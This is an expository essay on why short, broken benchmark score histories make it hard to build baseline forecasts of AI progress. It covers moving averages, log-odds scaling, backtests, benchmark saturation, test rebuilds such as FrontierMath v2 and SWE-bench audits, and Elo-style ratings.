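# Short benchmark histories and the problem of baselines in forecasting AI progress

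## Benchmark score histories and baseline forecasts

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let them compare models. Many forecasts about AI are therefore forecasts of benchmark scores, and judging such a forecast requires a simple baseline to compare it with. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) used a moving average of past improvements as the baseline for records in speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible. They found a good moving average "tricky" to construct for machine learning benchmarks because the data were too scarce. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the paper, reports in its summary, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, that the longest-running benchmarks have around a dozen improvements.

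### Scores, records and improvements

A benchmark might consist of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and a model's score might be the percentage it gets right. The benchmark's score history consists of the dated results of every model tested on it. A result better than every earlier one is a record (machine learning papers usually call this "state of the art", or SOTA), and the step from one record to the next is an improvement.

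Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has successive record scores of 40, 52, 60, 65 and 67 percent, which gives four improvements of 12, 8, 5 and 2 percentage points. If the next model scores 63, the score history gains an entry but the list of records does not change. A popular benchmark can therefore have a long score history but very few improvements for an averaging rule to use.

### Why a forecast needs a baseline

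A small forecast error may only mean that little changed, so it helps to compare it with the error of a no-change forecast. Suppose the record on this benchmark is 67 in January, a forecaster predicts 67.5 for February, and no new record arrives. The forecast misses by only half a point, but a no-change forecast would have been exactly right.

In a famous case from meteorology, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing routine tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country in 1884. He made 2,803 forecasts, of which only 100 called for a tornado, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) reports that Finley claimed 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic, Gilbert, pointed out in 1884 that Finley could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

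Stephenson also shows that Finley's forecasts had real skill. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and Finley correctly forecast 28 of them, whereas random forecasts issued at the same rate would have gotten about two. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have missed all 51, but it scores higher on percentage correct because that measure gives so little weight to rare events. Similarly, a rule that forecasts no change in a benchmark record does well in every month without a jump but misses every jump. So the baseline and the error measure have to be chosen together.

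Forecasters have a vocabulary for this. The Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR separates accuracy, the agreement between forecast and outcome, from skill, which is relative accuracy. One way to put skill into a number is to divide the forecast's error by the baseline's error, so that anything below 1 beats the baseline. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends relative measures of this kind, and warns that on some series even complex methods end up mostly following the last observation, with gains of a few percent over the rule that does nothing else. (Writers on forecasting often call such a rule a "benchmark" too. "Baseline" avoids the collision.)

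A simple forecasting rule can be surprisingly hard to beat. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, using today's share price as the forecast of future prices outperforms the great majority of professional forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which covers language models that make forecasts, argues that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on which questions went into the test. The same is true of forecasts of benchmark scores, where an average error of two points is poor if the benchmark has barely moved in a year and excellent if it has gained forty points.

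### Three mechanical rules

The no-change forecast is simply the latest record, which is 67 on the invented benchmark. It is also called the naive forecast, persistence, or the zero-improvement baseline.

The strength of the no-change forecast as a baseline depends on the question. It is always wrong about the value of the next record, since a new record by definition exceeds the old one. When the question is what the record will be on a fixed date, such as the first of March, the forecast is exactly right if nobody sets a new record before then. Beating it therefore means much less for forecasts of the next record than for forecasts of the record on a given date.

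A simple moving average is the mean of the last few values. The mean of the last three improvements is (8 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 5, and adding 5 to the current record gives a forecast of 72.

The baseline averages improvements rather than scores because an average of past scores lags behind a rising series. Here, the mean of the last three scores is 64, which is below the current record, and a record can't fall. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, shows the same lag. It smooths a series that climbs from 6.4 to 22.4, and by the last observation the smoothed forecast has reached only 15.4. A series that climbs steadily has improvements of roughly constant size, so their average can keep up with it.

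The exponential moving average uses all the past values but lets the older ones count for less. It keeps a running average m and updates it each time a new value x arrives:

m(new) = a·x + (1−a)·m(old)

The smoothing weight a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest value counts. With a = 0.5, the running average starts at the first improvement, 12. The second improvement moves it to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 10. The third moves it to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, and the fourth to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 4.75. The forecast for the next record is 67 + 4.75 = 71.75.

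This is close to 72 because the simple and exponential averages here use data with the same mean age. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University, compares the two kinds of average by this measure. The mean age is (k+1)/2 steps for a simple average of k values and 1/a steps for an exponential average, so both equal 2 when k = 3 and a = 0.5.

When a = 1, the running average uses only the latest value. Nau notes that this gives the no-change forecast when applied to scores. Applied to improvements, it predicts that the last step will repeat, which here means 69. When a = 0, the running average stays at its starting value. Between these extremes, the choice of a often matters little if the series is long. In Nau's example of 99 observations that wander around a slowly shifting level, typical errors are 98 to 101 for any a from 0.2 to 0.5, compared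 with 122 for the no-change forecast.

The choice of a matters a good deal in a short series. At a = 0.5, the four improvements in the invented history have weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, from oldest to newest. At a = 0.2, the first improvement, 12, has 51% of the weight because the average starts there, and the forecast rises to about 75.4.

Both averages are also biased upward on this history, because an average of shrinking improvements is always larger than the latest one. The last improvement was 2 points, but the averages predict a step of about 5. Either forecast could still turn out to be closer. If the next record is 68, the no-change forecast of 67 misses by 1 point and the simple average's forecast of 72 misses by 4. If the next record is 73, they miss by 6 and 1, respectively.

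These averages don't predict when the next record will come. They would be 72 and 71.75 whether the five records were set within five months or across five years, because they ignore the time between records. Erdil and Sevilla therefore treat the size of the next improvement and its timing as separate problems. A forecast for a fixed date needs estimates of both. If there is an even chance that exactly one new record is set before that date, and otherwise none is, an expected step of 5 points gives an expected score of 69.5.

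### Exponential weights, exponential growth, exponential decay

The word "exponential" turns up in this subject with several meanings, and they are easy to run together.

The word "exponential" in "exponential moving average" describes the weights, which shrink by the same factor with each step into the past. MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* gives the value j steps before the newest a weight of a(1−a)^j, where a is the smoothing constant, and includes a further term for the starting value. The person doing the averaging chooses this weighting, so it doesn't show whether the series is rising, falling or flat.

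A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A January 2025 abstract on the website of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS) reports that patents, publications, machine learning benchmarks and an index built from them show exponential growth at roughly constant rates over long periods, with patents and publications doubling every ten years. A percentage score cannot itself grow this way for long, since a score of 67%, for example, cannot double without exceeding 100%.

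Exponential decay of improvements means that each improvement is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction were two thirds, improvements that began at 12 points would continue at 8, 5.3 and 3.6. Their total would approach 36 points, so a benchmark score that began at 40 would level off at 76. Erdil and Sevilla compared this pattern with power-law decay, in which improvements shrink by a smaller proportion with each new record. Both patterns describe how improvements change from one record to the next, whereas growth is measured over calendar time.

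The difficulty of the tasks that models can handle might double on a regular schedule while improvements on one benchmark shrink, and an analyst might average those shrinking improvements with exponential weights, all without contradiction.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The apparent slowdown in the invented history depends on the scale used to measure progress. Going from 65% to 67% lowers the failure rate from 35% to 33%, which removes about 6% of the remaining errors. Going from 95% to 97% is also a gain of 2 points, but it removes 40% of the remaining errors.

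The usual remedy is to convert scores into log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). They are zero at a score of 50% and have no limit in either direction as the score approaches 0% or 100%, so a one-point gain near either end changes the log-odds more than a one-point gain in the middle. Using error rates instead of scores only flips the sign.

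Now shift the whole invented history up by thirty points and compare.

| | Scores (%) | Improvements in points | Improvements in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original history | 40, 52, 60, 65, 67 | 12, 8, 5, 2 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.21, 0.09 |
| Thirty points higher | 70, 82, 90, 95, 97 | 12, 8, 5, 2 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.75, 0.53 |

The two histories have identical improvements in percentage points. In log-odds, the original still slows down, while the higher one improves nearly steadily until its last step. The choice of scale also determines whether the baseline forecasts a possible score. For the higher history, adding the mean of the last three improvements in percentage points puts the next record at 102%, while averaging in log-odds and converting back gives 98.4%. For the original history, which is in the middle of the range, the forecast changes only from 72% to about 71.5%.

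Using log-odds assumes that a score of 100% is attainable. If some of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the true ceiling is lower, and the scale stretches score differences near 100% instead of near that ceiling.

### Backtests

A backtest checks how well a rule forecasts without waiting for new results. The analyst sets aside the end of the series, fits the rule to the earlier results, and then, without refitting it, compares its forecasts with the results set aside. Nau explains that these results should come from the end partly because forecasters care about the near future and partly because these rules need an unbroken run of earlier values.

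Backtests are useful because a rule nearly always looks better on the data that shaped it. Nau fits three smoothing rules to 150 months of American housing starts and tests them on the following 30. Their typical errors rise from about 74 to between 110 and 113, partly because the numbers are larger late in the series. In percentage terms, the errors grow only from about 4% to a little under 5%, which he finds reassuring. A backtest can also be too easy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that some backtest questions have trivial answers. Similarly, a run of months without a new record would be a trivial test for the no-change rule.

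A backtest on the invented history forecasts each record in turn, using only what came before it. The table gives the absolute error of each forecast in percentage points.

| Latest known record | Next record | No change | Exponential average, a = 0.5 | Mean of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 60 | 8 | 4 | not available |
| 60 | 65 | 5 | 5 | not available |
| 65 | 67 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

The average miss is nearly equal for the two methods, at 5 points for no change and 4.8 for the exponential average. The exponential average is clearly better on squared error, which penalizes large misses more, at 23.8 against 31. An analyst who tried every smoothing weight on these same tests and kept the best would choose a = 1 and report an average miss of 3.3. But that number only measures how well the weight fits the past, since nobody could have known in advance to choose it. A fair test would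 use one stretch of history to choose the weight and another to test it, and five records are too few for both. The mean of the last three improvements is even harder to test, because it needs three improvements to make a forecast and a fourth to check it, so the whole history allows only one test.

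## How many results benchmarks collect, and why their histories end

The invented benchmark in the previous section had five records, and most real benchmarks have fewer. The widest count comes from Papers With Code, a website that collected machine learning papers and tabulated their scores on each benchmark. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 of the site's benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with results up to mid-2021. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results at three or more different dates, with similar shares in language (50%) and vision (52%).

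A benchmark with results from three dates may have fewer than three records. Ott and colleagues needed longer series to study the shape of progress, so they kept only runs of at least five records over at least a year. Only 654 benchmarks, 17% of the total, met this standard. Even some of these had histories no longer than the invented one, which allowed only one test of the three-step average.

Researchers also concentrate on a few datasets. Among the language datasets whose first results date from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. The median was 14 papers in a sample of the most used datasets from that year, and 2 in a sample of the least used. So even a popular dataset might have results from only a dozen or so papers, and not all of them set a record.

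### Three shapes of progress

Papers often score one benchmark by several metrics, so the 654 benchmarks supplied 1,079 series. Ott and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the series by shape. In 460 of them (43%), the record rose fairly steadily. In 378 (35%), it came close to its final level early, and in 241 (22%), it stayed almost flat for a long time and then jumped.

The best baseline depends on the shape, since an average of past improvements suits a steady rise and the no-change forecast suits a flat stretch. A forecaster can't know the shape in advance, whereas Ott and colleagues gave the algorithm each complete series, rescaled so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. "Early saturation" therefore means closeness to the best score that anyone reported, which may be far below 100%. A benchmark that researchers abandoned after one good result looks the same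 as one that models solved. A record that has stood for two years may belong to a benchmark on which scores will not improve further, or to one on which they are about to jump.

### What the missing records do to the count

Ott and colleagues estimated how incomplete Papers With Code was. They drew 20 datasets at random and collected the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 citing papers and found 14 that reported a new record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would report records. Papers With Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that number.

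That estimate depends on only 14 papers. A standard 95% interval around 14 in 365 is about 2.3% to 6.3%. That would put coverage between a fifth and a little over a half, which leaves a large gap even at the top of the range.

If a benchmark had twelve records and each had a one-in-three chance of reaching the website, the website would show four of them on average. About 63% of such benchmarks would show fewer than five and so fail the five-entry test, even though their real histories were as long as any that Epoch AI describes. A low count in this archive therefore partly reflects results that its contributors didn't enter.

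The gaps also distort the improvements that remain. If the record went from 70 to 73 to 77 and the middle paper is missing, the archive shows one improvement of 7 points instead of two smaller ones. A moving average fitted to such data would predict that records are rarer and larger than they are. Gaps can also bias the data in the other direction, because a listed result can look like a record when an unlisted paper had already beaten it.

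Multiplying every history by three would overestimate the number of results, though. Contributors were probably more careful with famous benchmarks than with obscure ones, and Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that most of the omitted papers had few citations. Many of the benchmarks were also only a year or two old when the data ended. The safest reading is that most benchmarks had short public histories in 2021, though a smaller share than the tables suggest.

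### How quickly the popular benchmarks fill up

Many benchmarks in Papers With Code have short histories because few people used them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks for language models to see whether each could still tell the best models apart. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer do this and scores are near the ceiling.

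Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise to be expected from a test of that size. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of questions, the calculation is:

SE = √[(s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is an estimate of the random error in the gap, and R is the gap measured in units of that error. When the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as their scores spread out.

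On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The formula gives an error of 3.4 points, so the 1-point gap is only 0.3 times the error, and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the first and fifth scores were still 11.4 points apart, and the index was 0.22.

The formula divides by the square root of n, while the usual error formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because the 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate. This makes 500 questions count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the error on MATH-500 would shrink to 0.7 points and the index would drop to 0.14, from the top of their five bands to the second lowest. The five models would still be too close to separate by the usual 95% standard.

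Akhtar and colleagues ran this check on the whole sample. Using the full n changed the ranking of benchmarks little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band, they report. Their ranking is therefore more robust than their headline count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more.

Subject to that caution, 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were already above the line. The share was higher, at 54.5%, among those more than 60 months old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks had evidently stopped separating the best models before they were two years old, which is a problem for anyone who wants a long series.

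A high index also doesn't always mean that the tasks are solved. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the formula doesn't include how far the scores are from 100%. LiveBench, whose maintainers update its questions regularly, had an index of 0.99 when its top models scored about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and expect that a new kind of model could spread the scores out again, so some of the 29 histories may only have paused.

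### What predicted saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression with many benchmark properties at once. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger tests less so. The result for size partly reflects the formula for the saturation index, which includes test size. With the same scores, a larger test gets a lower index.

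Several features thought to protect benchmarks made no clear difference. Multiple-choice tests fared about the same as free-response tests. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to have held up better than English ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Popularity, measured by citations, had no significant effect after adjustment for age.

Akhtar and colleagues compared public and private tests and rejected the idea that hiding the questions delays saturation. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit, so the comparison deserves less weight than they give it.

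Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. The paper lists ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as one example that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. That soon became outdated for the original version, on which the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

The sample makes the record look better than it is. Most of the 60 benchmarks came from a list of 190 found in developers' reports, and those had to appear in at least five reports to qualify. Akhtar and colleagues also dropped benchmarks without a reasonably current leaderboard covering several models, including BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of more than 200 tasks. A typical benchmark would not have met these criteria, so the 60 show the histories that are easiest to study.

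### Fourteen months on FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI published in July 2025, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

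The benchmark's results span only fourteen months and are fewer than that suggests. The table shows some of the high scores from that period and how each came about.

| Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original problems |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original problems, run by hand in a web app with search |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original problems, with 3 technical failures marked wrong |
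| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original problems, tested before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected problems |

The early records differ by very little. GPT-5 Pro beat the next model by one problem out of 48, a margin that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% had a standard error of 6 percentage points. Three of its failures were caused by errors in the connection to the model, and it would have scored 25% if it had solved those problems. A forecast based on the average of such small improvements therefore depends a good deal on luck.

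Testing methods also changed. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept hitting it. Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, strong models under the new limit. Two months later it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could regrade old answers to one of them, but it had to run the other again, and did so only for models that had scored above 10%. As a result, the older and weaker scores in the benchmark's history came from a slightly different test.

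The largest break came in 2026. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. It released a corrected second version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of problems had errors. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

The step from 38% to 97.6% therefore can't be read as one improvement. Part of it came from better models and part from a better test, since a model can't get credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's repost of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the order of models broadly similar. Epoch AI again recalculated scores for only a selection of notable models, so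 the two effects can be separated for those models, while the old series stops in June for the rest.

The replacement benchmark starts with scores close to zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. The benchmark leaves plenty of room for new records, but it has no history yet for an averaging rule to use.

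### Faulty tests and rebuilt ones

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software, using 500 tasks with automatic tests that check each repair. For a time it was the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

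About 82 of the audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task correctly might still be marked wrong on many of these, so its score could stall in the eighties. Scores much above that level would partly reflect familiarity with the expected answers. Akhtar and colleagues use this case to argue that a plateau can come from a defect in the test rather than a limit on the models. An analyst who fitted a levelling curve to the benchmark's scores would have mistaken the defect for a property of AI.

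Rebuilding a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. FrontierMath scores rose after a rebuild because the old version had marked correct answers wrong. Forecasters have no standard correction for joining an old series to a new one, so someone has to run the same models on both.

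### Two scores on one day

Even when the tasks stay the same, a model's score depends on the harness, meaning the software and tools evaluators use to run it. GPT-6 Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 gave an unusually clear example on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation's own report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives both that score and a second one of 62.7%.

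The foundation got 62.7% on its standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. It uses the lower figure for comparisons with other models. OpenAI's choice has some justification, since a customer may well use the model with those features switched on, but the two figures measure different things.

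The difference is larger than most improvements in any score history. In July the foundation had measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so the next increase was either about 33 points or about 70. A forecast of a 65% record in September would have been almost right or far off, depending on a detail that the forecast question might not have specified.

### An index with moving parts

Averaging several benchmarks is one way to avoid the limits of a single one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its Intelligence Index, but it also replaces the benchmarks in it, and did so often in 2026.

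| Date in 2026 | Version | Main change | Highest score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | removed three well-known tests | |
| 16 June | 4.1 | upgraded three tests, removed one, changed the weights | |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | new grading models | 63 |
| 4 September | 4.2 | removed GPQA Diamond, added two tests | |
| 7 September | 4.3 | upgraded one test, replaced another | 53 |
| 27 October | 5 | added two tests, upgraded three, removed three | 58 |

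The last column falls by 10 points between August and September and then regains half of the loss because the tests changed, not because AI got worse and then partly recovered. The September tests were harder. Even the August update, which barely changed the set of tests, raised scores slightly because the new graders were more reliable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis has good reasons for these changes. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. In January it had removed three other staples, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. People choosing a model today need tests that current models don't all pass, but replacing tests makes the index harder to use for forecasting, which requires the same tests over time.

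When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of the index, none of its nine tests had been included in their current form before 4 September. The choice of tests also affects comparisons between models. The change to version 5 increased the best closed model's lead over the best open-weights model from 3 points to 12. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model comparisons, therefore records the date of every score and warns that a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as the models.

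By November the index had a version 5.0.1, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gave the leading score as 65. Version numbers have become common on other benchmarks too. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's next model, lists nine benchmarks from the launch charts, and eight have version numbers. These numbers at least let readers see where a series breaks, which they can't do when a grader is changed without an announcement.

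Artificial Analysis evidently sees the problem, since it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5, meant to track models over time on one continuous scale.

### The lost archive and the retired models

Meta, the owner of Papers With Code, shut the site down on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The site was the source of the counts at the start of this section. The shutdown removed its live tables and the interface that let other programs fetch the data. Codesota hopes to replace the site, so it has an interest in stressing the loss, but Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025.

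Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) points to a final public copy of the old data on GitHub, with papers, methods and results, which nobody updates any more. Researchers can still repeat the work of Ott and colleagues up to mid-2025. After that date there is no common list, so researchers must assemble score histories from company announcements, individual leaderboards and papers.

In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r describes a new site that uses AI agents to extract results from papers, with a person checking them. He works on the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. So far he has covered only high-impact papers that he already knew to hold records. That is a sensible way to build a table of current leaders, but it leaves out the many results in between and the obscure benchmarks that nobody remembers to check.

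Missing results are hard to fill in later. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers withdraw old versions as new ones arrive. After that, nobody outside the company can run the withdrawn model on a new test or repeat an old test with a better harness. A benchmark created in 2026 can include older models only if they are still offered or have open weights, which anyone may keep. The repairs described above therefore have to be made while the models are still available. Epoch AI could still choose which models to rerun when it changed FrontierMath, but most of those models may be unavailable some years from now.

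### Few records, few dates, few comparable measurements

"Too little data" can mean three things, which call for different remedies. A benchmark may have few records, leaving hardly any improvements to average. Its results may cover few dates, leaving little evidence of how progress runs over time. Or it may have many results on many dates, but the results don't measure the same thing, as with the Artificial Analysis index.

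Faster model releases add results to a benchmark's history but do much less to lengthen it. Suppose scores scatter around a straight upward trend with a typical error of 4 points. Twelve results spread evenly over one year would give the yearly gain to within about 4 points. Cutting that uncertainty to 2 points would take about four times as many results in the same year, or 48, but only twelve if they were spread evenly over two years.

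Even this overstates the value of having many results from one year. Models released around the same time tend to share methods, so the errors in their scores aren't independent. And results from 2026 alone, however many there are, can't show how often the pace of progress changes from one year to the next.

Frequent releases may not add many records on a benchmark with a ceiling, because faster progress reaches the ceiling sooner. If models improve twice as fast and reach it in half the time, they may set about the same number of records. FrontierMath Tier 4 is also limited by its size. It has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 points, and a new record must beat the last by at least that much.

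A shortage of comparable measurements is the hardest kind to notice, because the table of results looks full. It is also the easiest to fix while old models are still available. Analysts can run a few of them on each new version of the benchmark and use the overlapping results to estimate how much the new version shifted scores. The main difficulty is deciding to do this in time.

### Measures that have lasted

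Some measures stay useful for much longer. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as their example of continuous growth. Researchers were working intensively on image classification by 2013 and were still setting records in 2021. They also kept producing new benchmarks, including harder variants that gave a model only a few examples to learn from. Image classification therefore outlasted many of its benchmarks. The same happened in language processing, where researchers did not stop setting records altogether on any established task.

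In the comparison of datasets from 2018, 35% of the most used had their own public leaderboard, while none of the least used did. The most used datasets also tended to serve more kinds of task. This doesn't prove that leaderboards attract users, since people may be more willing to build one for a dataset they expect to succeed.

Computer chess has a longer record than any of these. Enthusiasts have been rating chess programs against each other for some four decades, mostly with the system that Arpad Elo devised for human players. A program has no score out of 100. It has a rating, and the difference D between two ratings gives the expected share of points when the two play:

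E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The rating scale is the log-odds scale in different units, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 rating points.

In chess, unlike in a fixed test, the opponents improve. A program that beats every other program on the rating list becomes an opponent for the next one, which extends the scale upwards. Programs passed the best human players long ago, and their ratings still haven't reached a ceiling. The rules also stay the same, and games take few resources, so testers can play thousands. An old chess program is a file that still runs, so testers can match it against a new one today, which they can't do with a retired language model.

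The system also has weaknesses. Ratings are comparable only between programs on the same list, tested under the same time limits and on the same hardware. The best programs now draw so often that testers may start games from lopsided positions to get decisive results. This changes the set of tasks, though the testers can replay old programs under the new conditions.

Language models have ratings of this kind too, but these haven't automatically produced long histories. Artificial Analysis used one for GDPval-AA, a test of office work. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a second version with a new reference point for the ratings, and in October it removed the test from its index. For his gallery, Raschka caps the ratings of another office-work test at 2,500 and converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, which reintroduces a ceiling that Elo's system doesn't need.

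## What averages and curves can show from a few results

Few benchmarks have close to the decades of results that computer chess has, so forecasters usually work with a handful of improvements. Standard statistical formulas show how uncertain such forecasts are and how far additional assumptions can reduce that uncertainty.

### The weight of the first improvement

When an exponential moving average starts at the first improvement, each later update multiplies that improvement's weight by 1−a. After n improvements, the first one still has a weight of

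(1−a)^(n−1)

With a = 0.2, this gives 51% after the invented benchmark's four improvements, as found earlier. After thirteen improvements, the longest run that Erdil and Sevilla found on any machine learning benchmark, the figure is 7%.

For the invented improvements of 12, 8, 5 and 2 points, the average at a = 0.2 predicts a next step of 8.4 points. This is above even their plain mean of 6.75 because the average relies mainly on the oldest value, although the method is supposed to favour recent ones.

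A forecaster can partly correct this by taking a weighted average of the four values, with weights in the proportions 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 from newest to oldest. The prediction then falls to 5.8 points, which still lags well behind the fall to 2 points.

A larger a reduces the lag. At a = 0.8, the prediction is 2.8 points, but it depends mostly on the latest value, so one lucky result can move it a long way. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of observations, which is the number of equally weighted values whose mean would be just as noisy. For an exponential average of a long series, it is

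(2−a)/a

This gives 9 values at a = 0.2, 3 at a = 0.5 and 1.5 at a = 0.8.

In a short series, a small smoothing weight a does not make the forecast steadier. The effective number of improvements being averaged is 1 divided by the sum of their squared weights. After four improvements, it is 2.9 at both a = 0.2 and a = 0.5, so the smaller a adds lag without reducing noise. After thirteen improvements, it is 8.7 at a = 0.2 and 3.0 at a = 0.5, so the smaller a does make the forecast steadier.

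TIBCO's software manual, in *Exponential Smoothing - Choosing the Best Value for Parameter α*, summarizes a 1985 review by Gardner, who reported that practitioners usually recommended setting the smoothing parameter α below 0.30. In a 1982 study of forecasting methods, however, values above 0.30 often gave the best forecasts. Gardner concluded that forecasters should estimate α from the data, but four improvements are too few for that.

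### How large the next improvement could be

A moving average gives a single number, but a forecaster also needs a range around it. Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements in log-odds and modelled the logarithm of their size. These logarithms had a standard deviation of about 1 around the fitted trend, so an improvement one standard deviation above the trend was about 2.7 times as large as expected.

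Suppose that the log sizes on one benchmark scatter independently around a constant mean, with normally distributed errors. After n improvements, the 95% prediction interval for the next log size extends this far on either side of their average:

t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the past log sizes. The 1 under the root represents the scatter of the next improvement, and 1/n represents the error in the estimated mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom. It is larger for short series because s is more uncertain when there are fewer results.

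If the natural logarithms of three improvements have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% prediction interval for the next one extends 4.97 either side of their mean (t = 4.30). The next improvement could then be anywhere from about 144 times smaller to 144 times larger than the central estimate. With thirteen improvements and the same standard deviation, the factor falls to about 10 (t = 2.18). It would still be about 7 for a forecaster who knew the true mean and standard deviation.

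These factors are easier to understand as scores. Suppose the record is 67% and the central estimate for the next improvement is 0.25 in log-odds, which would bring the score to about 72%. With three past improvements, the interval for the next record runs from just above 67% to almost 100%, so nearly any higher score would fall within it. With thirteen, it runs from 67.6% to 95.7%. Even if we knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, the interval would still run from about 68% to 92%, because individual improvements vary so much in size.

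The calculation also assumes that s is exactly 1, but three values can easily give a very different estimate. If the true standard deviation is 1, the estimate from three improvements will fall between 0.16 and 1.9 in 95% of samples. The resulting factors range from about 2 to about 14,000. Across repeated samples, 95% of such intervals still contain the next improvement. But an analyst whose three improvements happen to be similar will report a narrow interval with no sign that anything is wrong.

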